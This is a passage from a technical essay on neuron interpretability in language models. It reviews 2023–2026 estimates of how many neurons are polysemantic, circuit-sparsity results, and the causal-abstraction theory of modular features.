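Even if the path is real, the finished neuron isn't monosemantic under every definition of a feature. If a feature is a property that people can name, this neuron has at least two. Later layers also still have to distinguish "iy" from "do it yourself", so the problem of the 25 connections shrinks but doesn't go away. However, the mixture is no longer arbitrary. Under superposition, a network could have mixed its features in many almost equally good ways, so we can infer almost nothing about a neuron's other meanings from one of them. If neurons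 grow by generalizing, one meaning is a good clue to where the rest will be.

### Published replies

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and the first published reactions were mostly about its importance. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026) summarizes three skeptical ones. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch and says it doesn't make the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center says that people understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic idea of the field. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it significantly changed the overall picture of interpretability.

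As summarized there, none of these replies disputes the results from the retrained vision models. Hilton's figure is about how much people have understood so far, which could be tiny even if every neuron were readable. Cammarata has said that some readers took the claims too far, and that it is still an open question how much combinations of neurons matter.

The InceptionV1 results don't settle that question for language models, which have to represent far more than InceptionV1's 1,000 image classes. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) addresses the dispute for language models by measuring how many neurons 23 open models need for each token.

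## How many neurons in current models are polysemantic

Estimates of the share of readable neurons in language models rose from under 2% in 2023 to about 90% in 2026, but both the models and the measurements changed in that time. A neuron can respond to unrelated inputs and still add the same thing to the residual stream every time. A prediction can also depend on a small number of neurons even if each of them affects other predictions too.

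### The estimates of 2023

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 to write a short explanation of each of the 307,200 neurons in GPT-2 XL, based on passages marked with the neuron's activations. A simulator then predicted the neuron's activation on each token using only the explanation. The score measured how closely the predictions followed the real activations, with 1 as a perfect match.

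OpenAI's summary of the work reports over 1,000 neurons with explanations that scored at least 0.8, which is about 0.3% of the total. Cammarata, who had the idea for the project, puts the share of interpretable neurons at about 1.7% by the project's most generous measure, roughly five times as high.

A low score could mean that the neuron was polysemantic or that the explanation was bad. GPT-4 wrote worse explanations than people did, and scores rose when a more capable model wrote the explanations. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability* adds that scores were generally low and fell further in deeper layers.

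The other well-known figure comes from *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), which tested sparse autoencoders on a small one-layer transformer. A rater scored the transformer's neurons on a rubric with a maximum of 14. The median neuron scored 0, which according to Cammarata meant that the rater couldn't form any hypothesis about it. The autoencoder's directions scored much higher, and after results like this many researchers stopped studying neurons directly.

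### One neuron for two Johns

In both 2023 projects, researchers judged neurons mainly by the inputs that activate them, which can miss what a neuron does to the output. Shone and Dunlap compared the output that the "John" neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct promotes with an automated description of when it activates. The neuron promotes the name "John" for both the password cracker and the Gospel author, but the description doesn't mention John.

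The difference between what activates the neuron and what it adds matters in practice. Using the neuron to detect questions about hacking would produce false alarms on questions about the Gospels, but this would not be a problem when using its output vector to make the model say "John".

*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) distinguishes two tests of a neuron's description. An observational test checks whether the neuron is active on all inputs that refer to the concept and on no others. An intervention test checks whether the neuron carries the concept's effect on later computation. The description "promotes the name John" could pass the intervention test but fail the observational one, because the neuron needn't be active every time a text mentions someone called John.

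The 2026 studies fall into similar groups. A further group counts how many neurons a model needs, without testing what those neurons mean. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) belongs to this group.

| Study | What it measures | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | neuron poles with one main job | about 90% |
| Shone and Dunlap | sampled cases in which a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once | about 1% or fewer |
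| Tigges and colleagues | rise in loss after removing the weakest 92.2% of expert activations | 2.9% |
| Arora and colleagues | neurons that control the choice between a singular and a plural verb | about 200 |
| inneratom-ai | neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needs per token | about 286,000 |

The last two results differ by a factor of more than a thousand, but both can be right because choosing between "is" and "are" requires a much smaller part of a model than predicting every token of ordinary text.

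### What a neuron adds

A neuron always adds a multiple of the same output vector w, so the context can change only the size and sign of its contribution. But w may not have one readable meaning. For example, it could be the sum of a vector for "John" and a vector for "purple".

To read output vectors, Shone and Dunlap used the J-lens, a tool that Anthropic researchers had described on their Transformer Circuits Thread earlier in 2026. The lens estimates how a small change to the residual stream at one layer typically changes the final layer, averaged over many prompts and positions. Multiplying the result by the model's output matrix shows which tokens the change makes more likely. In symbols, a neuron at a layer with average effect J changes the token scores by roughly

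a × U J w

where a is the neuron's activation and U is the matrix that turns the final vector into token scores.

They found that a neuron contributes two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is a share of cases, not of neurons. The result would be 1% if every neuron were polysemantic but both meanings mattered in only one case out of a hundred, or if only one neuron in a hundred were polysemantic but both its meanings mattered every time.

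The words "at once" also matter, because a neuron can have two effects across all its uses but only one visible effect in each case. This would happen if w contained both "John" and "purple", but later layers did not use the purple part whenever the text was about people. The averaging in the J-lens can also hide effects. If a neuron raises a word's score in half of the prompts and lowers it by the same amount in the other half, its average effect on that score is zero.

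Shone and Dunlap also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that the outputs kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. To make the model get a fact wrong, they usually had to switch off many neurons, so a fact doesn't necessarily have its own neuron even when individual neurons are readable. The neurons involved generally represented concepts related to the fact.

In their second post, Shone and Dunlap selected neurons to use as tools. The neurons were generally better at spotting harmful text than keyword or similarity searches, but classifiers trained on labelled examples usually did better still. As steering vectors, the neurons worked about as well as trained methods. We would expect these results if neurons' outputs were cleaner than the inputs that activate them. But because the researchers chose neurons that looked suitable, we can infer little about the typical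 neuron.

### One main job for 90% of poles

Cammarata audited neurons in Qwen3-32B, and gives these estimates for their poles:

- Roughly 90% have one main job, often with small related offshoots.
- About 7% have two related jobs.
- About 2% to 4% are not yet understood.

Cammarata calls the audits preliminary and reports similar results for other models, including some with trillions of parameters. Qwen3-32B has 25,600 neurons in each of 64 layers, with two poles each, or about 3.3 million poles in total. A remainder of 2% to 4% is therefore about 65,000 to 130,000 poles.

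The 90% figure also counts poles, while the 2023 estimates counted neurons. If the two poles of a neuron were independent, both would have a single job in 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons, and many of those neurons would still do two different things, one at each pole. The 90% and 1.7% figures therefore measure different quantities. This isn't an argument against the audit, since researchers can treat the poles separately. The distinction mattered less for GPT-2, because its activation function never gives values far below zero.

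#### Weak activations

The number of things a neuron appears to respond to also depends on whether we count its weaker activations. Cammarata describes a Donald Trump neuron that responds more weakly to MAGA hats and people associated with him, and a Titanic neuron that responds more weakly to other voyages and steam engines. When he counted only strong activations, about 97% of neurons in the samples he examined more closely were not arbitrary mixtures, but those samples were small.

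*Neurons Speak in Ranges* gives a reason to be careful with such cut-offs. It reports that even neurons that stand out for one concept consistently respond to others, and that different concepts tend to produce activations of different sizes, with little overlap. Suppose a neuron has activations around 6 for legal text and around 2 for cooking. It would count as polysemantic with a cut-off of 1, but as a neuron for legal text alone with a cut-off of 4. Under either cut-off, the size of an activation is usually enough to tell which concept caused it.

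One defense of ignoring weak activations is that they have little effect. Tigges and colleagues found that neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B exert most of their influence when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A neuron's rare strong activations are then a fair summary of its effect on the model, even if they leave out much of what it responds to.

#### What counts as one job

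As with "John", some of the inputs that activated the Titanic neuron looked unrelated until someone considered what came after them. Cammarata found that the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat". The tool had missed this because it used only the preceding text.

Explanations like this can make the count of a neuron's functions more accurate, but they also give researchers more freedom to find a unifying description. The same data would give a different percentage if the audit counted equivalent idioms in two languages as two things. Cammarata accepts this but thinks it matters little compared with why things share a neuron. He thinks they mostly do because neurons extend their functions to nearby concepts during training. But anyone listing everything a model represents still needs to know how many entries each neuron requires.

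inneratom-ai plans a labelling study to test the 90% figure. Such a study would be most useful if it fixed the cut-off and the rule for merging concepts before anyone looked at the neurons.

### Grouping activations by circuit

Tigges and colleagues tried to make the definition of a neuron's "job" depend less on whether people see its inputs as similar. They traced which earlier parts of the model drive each neuron and which later parts use its output, then grouped the neuron's activations by these connections into what they call modes. Two inputs on different subjects can belong to the same mode if the neuron handles them the same way.

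By this measure, most neurons have either a single mode or one mode that matters far more than the rest. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also has a rare mode for tornadoes. A list of its meanings would have two entries, but weighting the modes by their causal effect makes it almost entirely a Colorado neuron. The weighting makes sense for someone who wants to explain the model's usual predictions. It is riskier for someone searching for dangerous behavior, which might depend on a rare mode.

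They acknowledge that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic. Their claim is that the number of functions is usually small enough to describe.

### Testing the descriptions

To check whether descriptions of neurons are accurate, Tigges and colleagues had AI agents experiment on neurons and write descriptions of them. They then tested the descriptions in three ways:

- **Detection.** A judge model that had read the description decided whether the neuron would be active in a passage. It was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text.
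- **Simulation.** A model used the description to predict strong activations token by token. Putting the predictions in place of the removed neuron repaired 73% of the repairable damage.
- **Writing new text.** Agents wrote passages that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a corpus of 10 billion tokens.

The detection test is fairly easy when the comparison passages are random text. A judge who knows only that a neuron is related to Colorado can separate the passages that activate it from random ones without knowing whether it responds to the state, to mountains or to skiing. The test would be harder if the comparison passages were about Utah.

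A judge can also be much less reliable on ordinary text than its accuracy on such a test suggests. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in 1 passage out of 1,000, and the judge misclassifies 5% of both active and inactive passages. In 100,000 passages, it correctly flags 95 of the 100 where the neuron is active and wrongly flags 4,995 of the other 99,900, so fewer than 2% of the flagged passages activate the neuron. The real error rate on random text may be lower, but we can't infer that from 95% accuracy on the test alone.

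The simulation test is stricter because it measures the effect on the model. Suppose removing a neuron raises the loss by 0.010, and the best possible simulation could undo 0.008 of this. A simulation that recovers 73% of that 0.008 would undo about 0.006. The description then captures most of what the neuron's strong activations do, although the 73% doesn't count the remaining 0.002, which no simulation could undo.

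If new text written to fit a description activates the neuron, that is good evidence that the description isn't just a summary of known examples. But a passage about Colorado that strongly activates the neuron confirms only that Colorado matters, not whether other subjects activate it too.

#### Unfamiliar text

All these results also depend on which texts were used in the tests. Shone and Dunlap say researchers moved away from neurons partly because other researchers found in 2021 that a neuron's explanation could change with the dataset. If the tests used only articles about computer security, the "John" neuron would look like a neuron for password crackers, and nothing in those articles would reveal the mistake.

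testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, raises this objection to the work at Goodfire, the company where Cammarata and Tigges carried out their studies. Interpretability is most valuable when it predicts behavior in situations nobody has seen, so success on familiar text is weak evidence. The post suggests testing neurons on jailbreaks, gibberish, system prompts and tokens known to cause strange behavior. Another suggestion is to give the model observations from a randomly generated environment, whose rules it has to learn from the prompt, and ask it to predict the next one.

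It also proposes that an explanation should tell us more about what the model will do than we could learn from reading the prompt. "This neuron is active because the text is about Colorado" may well fail this standard. The "John" neuron comes closer to passing, since a reader of a question about password crackers might not guess which neuron will supply the answer, or that the same neuron supplies the name of an evangelist.

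### About 200 neurons for one task

Arora and colleagues set aside the question of what neurons mean and asked how many of them a particular behavior requires. They gave Llama 3.1 8B the beginnings of sentences, such as "The parents" or "The secretaries near the cars", and measured how much it preferred the correct form of the verb to the incorrect one. Call this preference m. They then chose a set of neurons, called a circuit, and set all the other neurons to their average activations. Two numbers describe how well the circuit accounts for the behavior:

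faithfulness = (m with only the circuit − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

completeness = (m without the circuit − m₀) / (m of the full model − m₀)

Here m₀ is the preference that remains when every neuron has its average value. Suppose the full model has a preference of 4 and m₀ is 0. If the circuit alone has a preference of 3.8, its faithfulness is 0.95. If the model without the circuit has a preference of 0.2, completeness is 0.05. The best values are 1 for faithfulness and, despite the name, 0 for completeness.

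About 200 neurons came close to both. This is a tiny share of those available, since the model has 458,752 neurons and the study counts a neuron separately at each position in the sentence. Circuits made from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller.

Earlier comparisons favored autoencoders over neurons, partly because they treated the coordinates of the vector that a feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream as neurons. Each coordinate mixes the contributions of thousands of actual neurons, and circuits built from these coordinates were about 100 times larger than circuits built from neuron activations. Arora and colleagues closed the rest of the gap between neurons and autoencoders with a better way to estimate each neuron's effect. The estimate replaces the model's nonlinear steps with linear approximations, but they tested the resulting circuits on the unmodified model.

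A small circuit doesn't show that its neurons are monosemantic. One of the 200 neurons could distinguish singular from plural in the test sentences and also respond to chess notation elsewhere, which the test would not detect.

#### From Dallas to Austin

Arora and colleagues also examined the meanings of neurons used in a task with several steps. They asked a chat version of the model for facts such as the capital of the state containing Dallas. For this question, they found 257 important neurons and selected 23 with meaningful descriptions. These 23 fell into six groups, including neurons for Dallas, for Texas and for saying the name of a capital.

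Increasing or decreasing a group's activations changed the model's most likely answer for five of the six groups. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name capitals of other states. Changing the activation of just one neuron in the capitals group, number 8079 in layer 23, made the model answer with the state instead of its capital for most of the 50 questions in the dataset.

These interventions show that some neurons have a clear role in a chain of reasoning, but not how common such neurons are, because the researchers picked the 23 by hand and left 234 out of the six groups. Arora and colleagues say a reasonably comprehensive circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily.

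### Neurons needed for every token

Tigges and colleagues measured sparsity across ordinary text instead of on one task. They used Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer has many small feed-forward networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. A shared expert also processes every token. For each token, the researchers kept the 320 strongest of the 4,096 activations in the chosen experts and set the rest to zero. They did not change the shared expert.

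The loss rose by 2.9%. If the loss was 2 before the change, the probability that the model typically gives to the correct token would fall from about 13.5% to 12.8%.

Leaving the shared expert alone makes the percentage look better. inneratom-ai calculated that the procedure keeps about 18% of the active neurons, instead of 7.8%, when the shared expert is counted. But that 18% includes every neuron in the shared expert, useful or not. When inneratom-ai ranked all the neurons together, the model needed only 12% of them to stay within the same loss.

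#### Larger models

The replication by inneratom-ai covered 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion parameters. Seventeen were dense, meaning that every token passes through the whole feed-forward layer. For each model, the replication measured how many of the strongest neurons must be kept for the loss to rise by at most 2.9%.

In all four dense families, larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5%. But the number of neurons grows much faster than the share falls, from about 37,000 in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 1.33 million in the largest, so the number needed for each token goes up:

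| Family | Smallest and largest model | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million and 27 billion parameters | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5 times |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion and 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1 times |
| OLMo | 1 billion and 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3 times |
| Granite | 2 billion and 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4 times |

The number matters more than the share to someone who wants to understand everything that goes into a prediction. Reading 286,000 descriptions for a single token would take more than three days at one per second.

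The increase could occur because each neuron in a larger model covers less, as when several neurons for specific kinds of car replace one neuron for cars, so it is not evidence that neurons in larger models have more meanings. The test also becomes stricter as models improve, because its limit is 2.9% of the model's loss. The limit is 0.087 for a model with a loss of 3 and 0.058 for a model with a loss of 2. Some of the extra neurons in larger models may be needed just to meet the tighter limit.

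#### What the router contributes

Routing can also make neurons look more selective than they are. If a router sends only legal text to an expert, a neuron in that expert will never be active on a recipe, even if it would activate strongly when given one.

inneratom-ai measured selectivity by how few distinct tokens produce a neuron's strongest activations. Expert neurons did unusually well, but only on the tokens that the router sent them. In two mixture-of-experts models, it then sorted the same tokens with k-means, a standard method that groups similar vectors, instead of the router. The neurons looked almost as selective, which suggests that much of the apparent cleanness in those models comes from sorting the tokens first.

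This may not apply to the model that Tigges and colleagues studied, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token's identity. inneratom-ai hasn't run the check on that model. Routing also can't explain Cammarata's result for Qwen3-32B, because that model is dense and has no router. Whether the neuron or the router excludes the recipes makes little difference when predicting what a model does in normal use. It would matter if an unusual prompt caused the router to send text to an expert that rarely receives text of that kind.

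### Random directions as a baseline

A researcher can list the inputs that score highest on any direction, including a random one. Szegedy and colleagues did this for image classifiers in *Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks* (2013) and found that the top-scoring images for random directions looked as coherent as those for neurons.

A direction that mixes neurons can have coherent top examples even when neurons are the more natural units. For example, a direction might combine two neurons with weights 0.6 and 0.8, where the first neuron reaches 50 on text about Texas and the second never exceeds 10. The first neuron then contributes up to 30 to the combined direction and the second at most 8, so the top examples will all be about Texas. Coherent top examples are therefore weak evidence that the neuron axes are special.

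Sparsity is better evidence, because a random rotation tends to destroy it. Suppose four neurons have the activations (10, 0, 0, 0). Keeping only the strongest activation preserves the whole vector. One rotation turns the vector into (5, 5, 5, 5), and keeping only one of the four then preserves a quarter of its squared length. Tigges and colleagues' finding that a model can lose most of its weaker activations is evidence of this kind, since it depends on which axes we use.

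The comparison by Arora and colleagues between neuron activations and the layer's output supports the same conclusion. The output coordinates are close to arbitrary mixtures of neurons, and they required circuits 100 times larger than neuron activations did. However, the two sets of coordinates differ in number as well as orientation, so this is not quite a test of random directions against neurons. Rotating the neuron activations would change only the orientation.

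Neither result shows that neurons are better than every other set of directions. A learned set might be just as sparse and easier for people to understand.

### Human raters and learned directions

In studies with human participants, people have found learned directions easier to interpret than neurons. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) reports three online experiments with 481 participants on two image classifiers, ResNet50 and VGG16. The experiments tested whether people could recognize a common pattern in the images that most activated a neuron or a learned direction, and extend it to new images. People did better with the learned directions in every experiment, and the advantage grew in deeper layers.

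ResNet50 was easier to interpret than VGG16, but this difference appeared only with learned directions, not with individual neurons. Colin and colleagues suggest that ResNet50 spreads its representations over more neurons. The result is a reason to be cautious about using neurons to decide whether models have become more interpretable since 2023.

In *Neuron-Based Explanations of Neural Networks Sacrifice Completeness and Interpretability*, Dey, Taylor and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion for AlexNet, an older image classifier. They compared its most important neurons with its most important principal components. The components accounted for more of what the network does, and participants in a user study found them significantly easier to interpret.

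Neither study tested a language model, and both used networks that predate the gated neurons in the 2026 studies. Participants in both judged only what activates a neuron or direction. The "John" neuron would do badly in such a test, because its top examples would include both password crackers and Gospels, and would not show participants what the neuron adds.

The advantage of learned directions in deeper layers fits both Cammarata's view that older image classifiers had trouble learning in their late layers and the view that superposition mixes their neurons. Repeating the experiments on his retrained InceptionV1 would help to separate the two. Most of the advantage should disappear if the older architecture was to blame, but if people still preferred learned directions by a wide margin, that would show that better training doesn't remove it.

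## Modular features as causal abstraction defines them

People find some directions easier to interpret than neurons, but this doesn't tell us whether the network uses those directions as separate quantities. Causal abstraction is a theory of when a simple causal model faithfully describes a more detailed one. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) uses this theory to define modular features, which we can set one at a time without disturbing the others. The definition takes several steps, and the two-neuron network with concepts A and B can illustrate most of them.

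### Causal models and ways to change them

A deterministic causal model has variables, a set of possible values for each variable, and a function for each variable, called its mechanism, that computes its value from the values of the variables. A solution is a choice of values that satisfies all the mechanisms. A transformer is a causal model whose variables are its inputs, activations and outputs, and whose mechanisms come from its architecture and weights. Once we fix the input, the only solution is the network's ordinary run on that input.

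Geiger and colleagues distinguish three ways to change such a model. In their example, the variable X takes a value from 0 to 9, and the variable Y is true when X is greater than 5.

| Change | Effect on a mechanism | Example |
|---|---|---|
| hard intervention | replaces it with a constant | Y is true whatever X is |
| soft intervention | replaces it with another function | Y is true when X is at most 5 |
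| interventional | computes a new mechanism from the old one | Y is the opposite of what its old mechanism gives |

Setting a neuron to a chosen value is a hard intervention. Setting concept A in the two-neuron network is not, because neither neuron gets a fixed value. If F1 and F2 are the values that the old mechanisms give to the two neurons, then B is (F1 − F2)/2, and setting A to 1 changes the neurons to

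h1 = 1 + (F1 − F2)/2

h2 = 1 − (F1 − F2)/2

The new mechanisms keep whatever value of B the old ones would have produced. This is why the theory needs interventionals.

### The two rules of an intervention algebra

Almost any change to a model counts as an interventional, so most interventionals don't set anything that we would call a feature. Geiger and colleagues single out collections of them that behave like hard interventions on separate variables, and call such a collection an intervention algebra. It has to obey two rules:

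1. We can set different variables in either order and get the same result.
2. If we set the same variable twice, the second setting replaces the first.

The rules let us simplify any sequence of settings by deleting each setting that a later one overwrites and sorting the rest. Geiger and colleagues prove that two sequences are equivalent exactly when they simplify to the same list.

Setting the digits of a whole number obeys both rules. If we set the tens digit of 347 to 9 and the ones digit to 2, in either order, we get 392, and setting the tens digit again replaces the 9. Reversing Y breaks the second rule because reversing it twice restores the original instead of leaving it reversed.

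Adding a steering vector also breaks the second rule, because a second addition doesn't replace the first. Erasing a direction doesn't break it, so in the refusal experiments by Arditi and colleagues, erasing set a quantity while adding only shifted it.

### Translating neurons into concepts

A translation is a reversible map τ from one complete description of a system to another. Every setting of the old variables corresponds to exactly one setting of the new ones. If F stands for all the old mechanisms together, the new mechanisms are

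F* = τ ∘ F ∘ τ⁻¹

which means that we translate the new variables back into the old ones, apply the old mechanisms, and translate the result forward again. No information is lost, so both models describe the same causal system at the same level of detail.

To set one of the new variables, we translate the activations, overwrite that variable, and translate back. Geiger and colleagues prove that these operations always form an intervention algebra. They also prove that intervening on the old model and then translating the solution gives the same result as making the matching intervention on the new model. They define modular features as variables that we get by translating the activations and whose settings form an intervention algebra.

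For the two-neuron network, the translation and its reverse are

τ(h1, h2) = ((h1 + h2)/2, (h1 − h2)/2)

τ⁻¹(A, B) = (A + B, A − B)

The table starts each time from an input with A = 0 and B = 1, for which the activations are (1, −1).

| What we set | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| A to 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| A to 1, then B to 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
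| B to 0, then A to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| neuron 1 to 2 | 2 | −1 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

Setting A to 1 changes both neurons and leaves B at 1. In the last row, we instead try to add A by setting neuron 1 to 2, its value when both concepts are present. Neuron 2 stays at −1, so A becomes 0.5 and B also changes, from 1 to 1.5. Neither new value is possible for a yes/no concept. Each neuron is polysemantic, but rotating the axes by 45 degrees and rescaling them gives coordinates that are modular features and match the concepts.

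The neurons are modular features too, under the translation that changes nothing, since we can set neurons 1 and 2 in either order. But we can't combine the two lists, because the order would then matter. If we set A to 1 and then neuron 1 to 0, the activations end at (0, 0), but in the opposite order they end at (1.5, 0.5). We can therefore use the definition to check whether the quantities within a list are separate from one another, but not to decide which list has the right meanings. Any other rotation of the two neurons would also give modular features, most of them meaningless.

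### Grouping variables under an algorithm

Geiger and colleagues connect features with meanings by comparing the network with a high-level model, such as an algorithm a person can understand. An alignment assigns each high-level variable a separate group of low-level variables, and may leave some low-level variables out. It also specifies which values of each group count as which value of the high-level variable.

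The high-level model is a constructive abstraction of the network if two procedures always give the same high-level values. In the first, we intervene on complete groups in the network, run it, and read off the high-level values. In the second, we make the matching intervention on the high-level model and run that instead. We can then use the high-level model to predict what the network does, even when we intervene on the network's intermediate steps.

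In the two-neuron network, reading A requires both neurons, and so does reading B. Because the groups can't overlap, no division of the neurons gives each concept its own group. After the translation, each concept has its own group, containing one variable. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) calls this combination of a translation and a grouping "abstraction-under-translation" and always defines it relative to a chosen class of translations.

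A small network from Geiger and colleagues shows how an alignment discards detail. It outputs the larger of two positive numbers:

Y1 = ReLU(x1 − x2), Y2 = ReLU(x2 − x1), Y3 = ReLU(x1 + x2)

Z = (Y1 + Y2 + Y3)/2

For the inputs 7 and 4, the three neurons have the values 3, 0 and 11, and the output is 7. Geiger and colleagues simplify this network in three steps. First, they leave out Y3, so that Z depends directly on the inputs. Then they merge Y1 and Y2 into one variable. Finally, they merge that variable's values into two, which indicate whether or not x1 is at least as large as x2. The resulting algorithm compares the inputs and returns the larger one.

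They present this algorithm as an abstraction of the network, but the last step fails the test. Suppose we run the network on 7 and 4 and set Y1 and Y2 to 0 and 3, the values they have for 4 and 7. The network still outputs (0 + 3 + 11)/2 = 7. The matching intervention on the algorithm marks the second number as larger, so the algorithm returns 4. The network's output depends on Y1 and Y2 only through their sum, which is the distance between the numbers, and not on which number is larger. If we merge the values by their sum instead, we get an algorithm that adds this distance to x1 + x2 and halves the result, and it passes. Both algorithms return the right answer for every pair of numbers, so we can only determine which one describes the network by intervening.

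### Linear and non-linear translations

Geiger and colleagues write that if the linear representation hypothesis is correct, rotations should be the only translations researchers need in this framework. They worry that the hypothesis is too restrictive to build into a theory, and prefer to treat each proposed set of features as an empirical claim that experiments can refute.

A linear translation multiplies the activation vector by an invertible matrix T. Each row of T is a linear probe that reads one feature, and the matching column of T⁻¹ is the vector that raises this feature by 1. Since T times T⁻¹ is the identity matrix, each probe gives 0 on the vectors of all the other features. Features that we can set separately in this way can therefore also be read separately, and the activation is a weighted sum of their vectors. A feature can be modular even if later layers don't use it, as with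 a neuron whose outgoing weights are all zero.

Rotations are a narrower class than invertible matrices and can separate only features whose vectors are perpendicular. In the earlier example, the network added (1, 0) for "cat" and (1, 1) for "happy". The matrix with rows (1, −1) and (0, 1) turns these into two modular features, but no rotation does. Features may therefore still be linear even if a search over rotations fails to separate them.

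Modular features don't have to be linear. A number's digits are modular features, although the map from the number to its digits isn't linear. The same is true of the two tokens in the onion, where h = x1 + 0.5x2 and each token is 1 or −1. Each of the four pairs of tokens gives a different value of h, so we can set either token separately as long as h has one of these values. But reading x2 from h requires a non-linear rule. Geiger and colleagues give the onion as a case where non-linear translations may be necessary. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026) also allows features that correspond to an angle or a length instead of a position along a line.

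The circle of weekdays requires less, because a rotation can put its plane on two coordinates and an alignment can then group both coordinates under one variable, the day. We need the angle and the length, which are nonlinear features, only if we want to set the day and its intensity separately.

#### Changing the description again

A researcher may want to translate features that already form groups of this kind, for example to compare two models. In *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?*, Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger (2026) proved that a translation preserves every constructive abstraction built on those groups if it makes reversible changes within each group and then reorders the coordinates. Any other reversible translation breaks at least one of these abstractions, though it may preserve others.

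Their example of an unsafe change starts with two yes/no variables, x1 and x2, that stand for separate concepts. The new variables are y2 = x2 and y1, which is 1 when x1 and x2 differ and 0 otherwise. The change is reversible, but setting x1 to 0 now means copying y2 into y1, so it is no longer a hard intervention. Reading the first concept also requires both new variables. The new model makes the same causal predictions, but each concept no longer has its own variable. For a concept such as the day of the week, the result suggests that two models could use different coordinates inside the weekday plane, and an intervention on the whole plane would still mean the same thing in both.

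#### Neuron poles

Cammarata's estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function treats a neuron's two poles as separate units, but they aren't separate modular features. If a neuron's activation is −2, its negative pole is at 2 and its positive pole is at 0. We can't set the positive pole to 3 and leave the negative pole at 2, because the neuron has only one activation. The modular feature is therefore the whole neuron, a variable whose positive values stand for one thing and whose negative values stand for another. The network can't represent both at once with that neuron, though the descriptions of the individual poles can still be correct.

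### Superposition and reversible translations

Superposition is harder to fit into this framework, because a layer in superposition has more features than dimensions. Englberger and Dhami (2025), in *Causal Abstractions, Categorically Unified*, illustrate the problem in a plane. If two concepts have perpendicular directions, each point in the plane corresponds to one pair of concept values, even if the directions don't line up with the axes. With three concepts in the plane, this correspondence fails.

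In the triangle of three feature vectors, the activation is zero both when all three features are on and when all three are off. Suppose we switch on all three, and the translation maps the result to "all off". Switching on feature 1 again should change nothing, but it moves the activation to w1, which violates the rules of an intervention algebra.

Allowing only combinations that occur in the data can make the map reversible, but it doesn't make the features modular. If at most two features are ever active, for example, the seven possible combinations land on seven different points. But modularity requires every combination to be available, and when features 1 and 2 are on, we can't switch on feature 3 without leaving the permitted set. This requirement conflicts with superposition, which works because most combinations of features are rare or absent.

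A non-linear translation can sometimes avoid this problem for yes/no features. If we lengthen w1 from 1 to 1.1, all eight combinations land on different points. However, "all on" and "all off" are then only 0.1 apart, so a small error in the activations could cause one to be mistaken for the other. If the strengths of the features vary continuously, no continuous translation can match three of them with two activations.

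Another response is to describe the layer in a larger space. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2022 that anyone who could list all the features could use compressed sensing to "unfold" the activations into those of a larger model without superposition. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt at this unfolding. Geiger and colleagues say that if an autoencoder reconstructed every activation perfectly, we could treat its encoder and decoder as a translation and its reverse. In practice, the reconstruction always has some error, so they call autoencoders approximate transformations of the network.

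A reversible translation would have to return every list of features that we might set, including lists that no input produces, so perfectly reconstructing the activations that occur would still not be enough. Suppose an autoencoder for the triangle reads feature i as ReLU(wᵢ · h) and reconstructs h by adding up the feature vectors. It makes no errors if inputs never have more than one active feature. Now take an input with only feature 1 active and set feature 2 to 1. The feature list becomes (1, 1, 0), which the decoder turns into w₁ + w₂. Reading this activation again gives (0.5, 0.5, 0).

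Researchers who study a single task may not need all the features. If the task's inputs never contain feature 3, we can use features 1 and 2 as the two coordinates of the triangle's plane and set them separately. This description fails when feature 3 appears, because feature 3 looks the same as features 1 and 2 both having the value −1.

### Interchange interventions

Researchers test an abstraction on a trained network with interchange interventions. While the network processes one input, the base, they replace some of its activations with those from another input, the source. They then make the matching swap in the algorithm and check whether the network and the algorithm give the same output.

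This procedure also helps complete the alignment, because we label the activations for a source input "true" if the algorithm's variable is true for that input. Values that no input produces have no label, so interventions that use them don't test the algorithm. Steering often uses such values. Geiger and colleagues point out that steering can change behavior through a vector that is the same for every input, and that an interchange intervention on such a vector would have no effect. Being able to control a model therefore doesn't show how it normally works.

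*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which swapping neurons fails although the algorithm is right. A network with two hidden neurons and no activation function computes "p and q" for inputs of 0 or 1. Its weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, and it answers "true" if the two neurons' values add up to more than 1.8.

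| Input (p, q) | h1 | h2 | h1 + h2 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | −0.34 | 0.94 | 0.60 | false |
| (1, 0) | 0.94 | 0.34 | 1.28 | false |
| (1, 1) | 0.60 | 1.28 | 1.88 | true |

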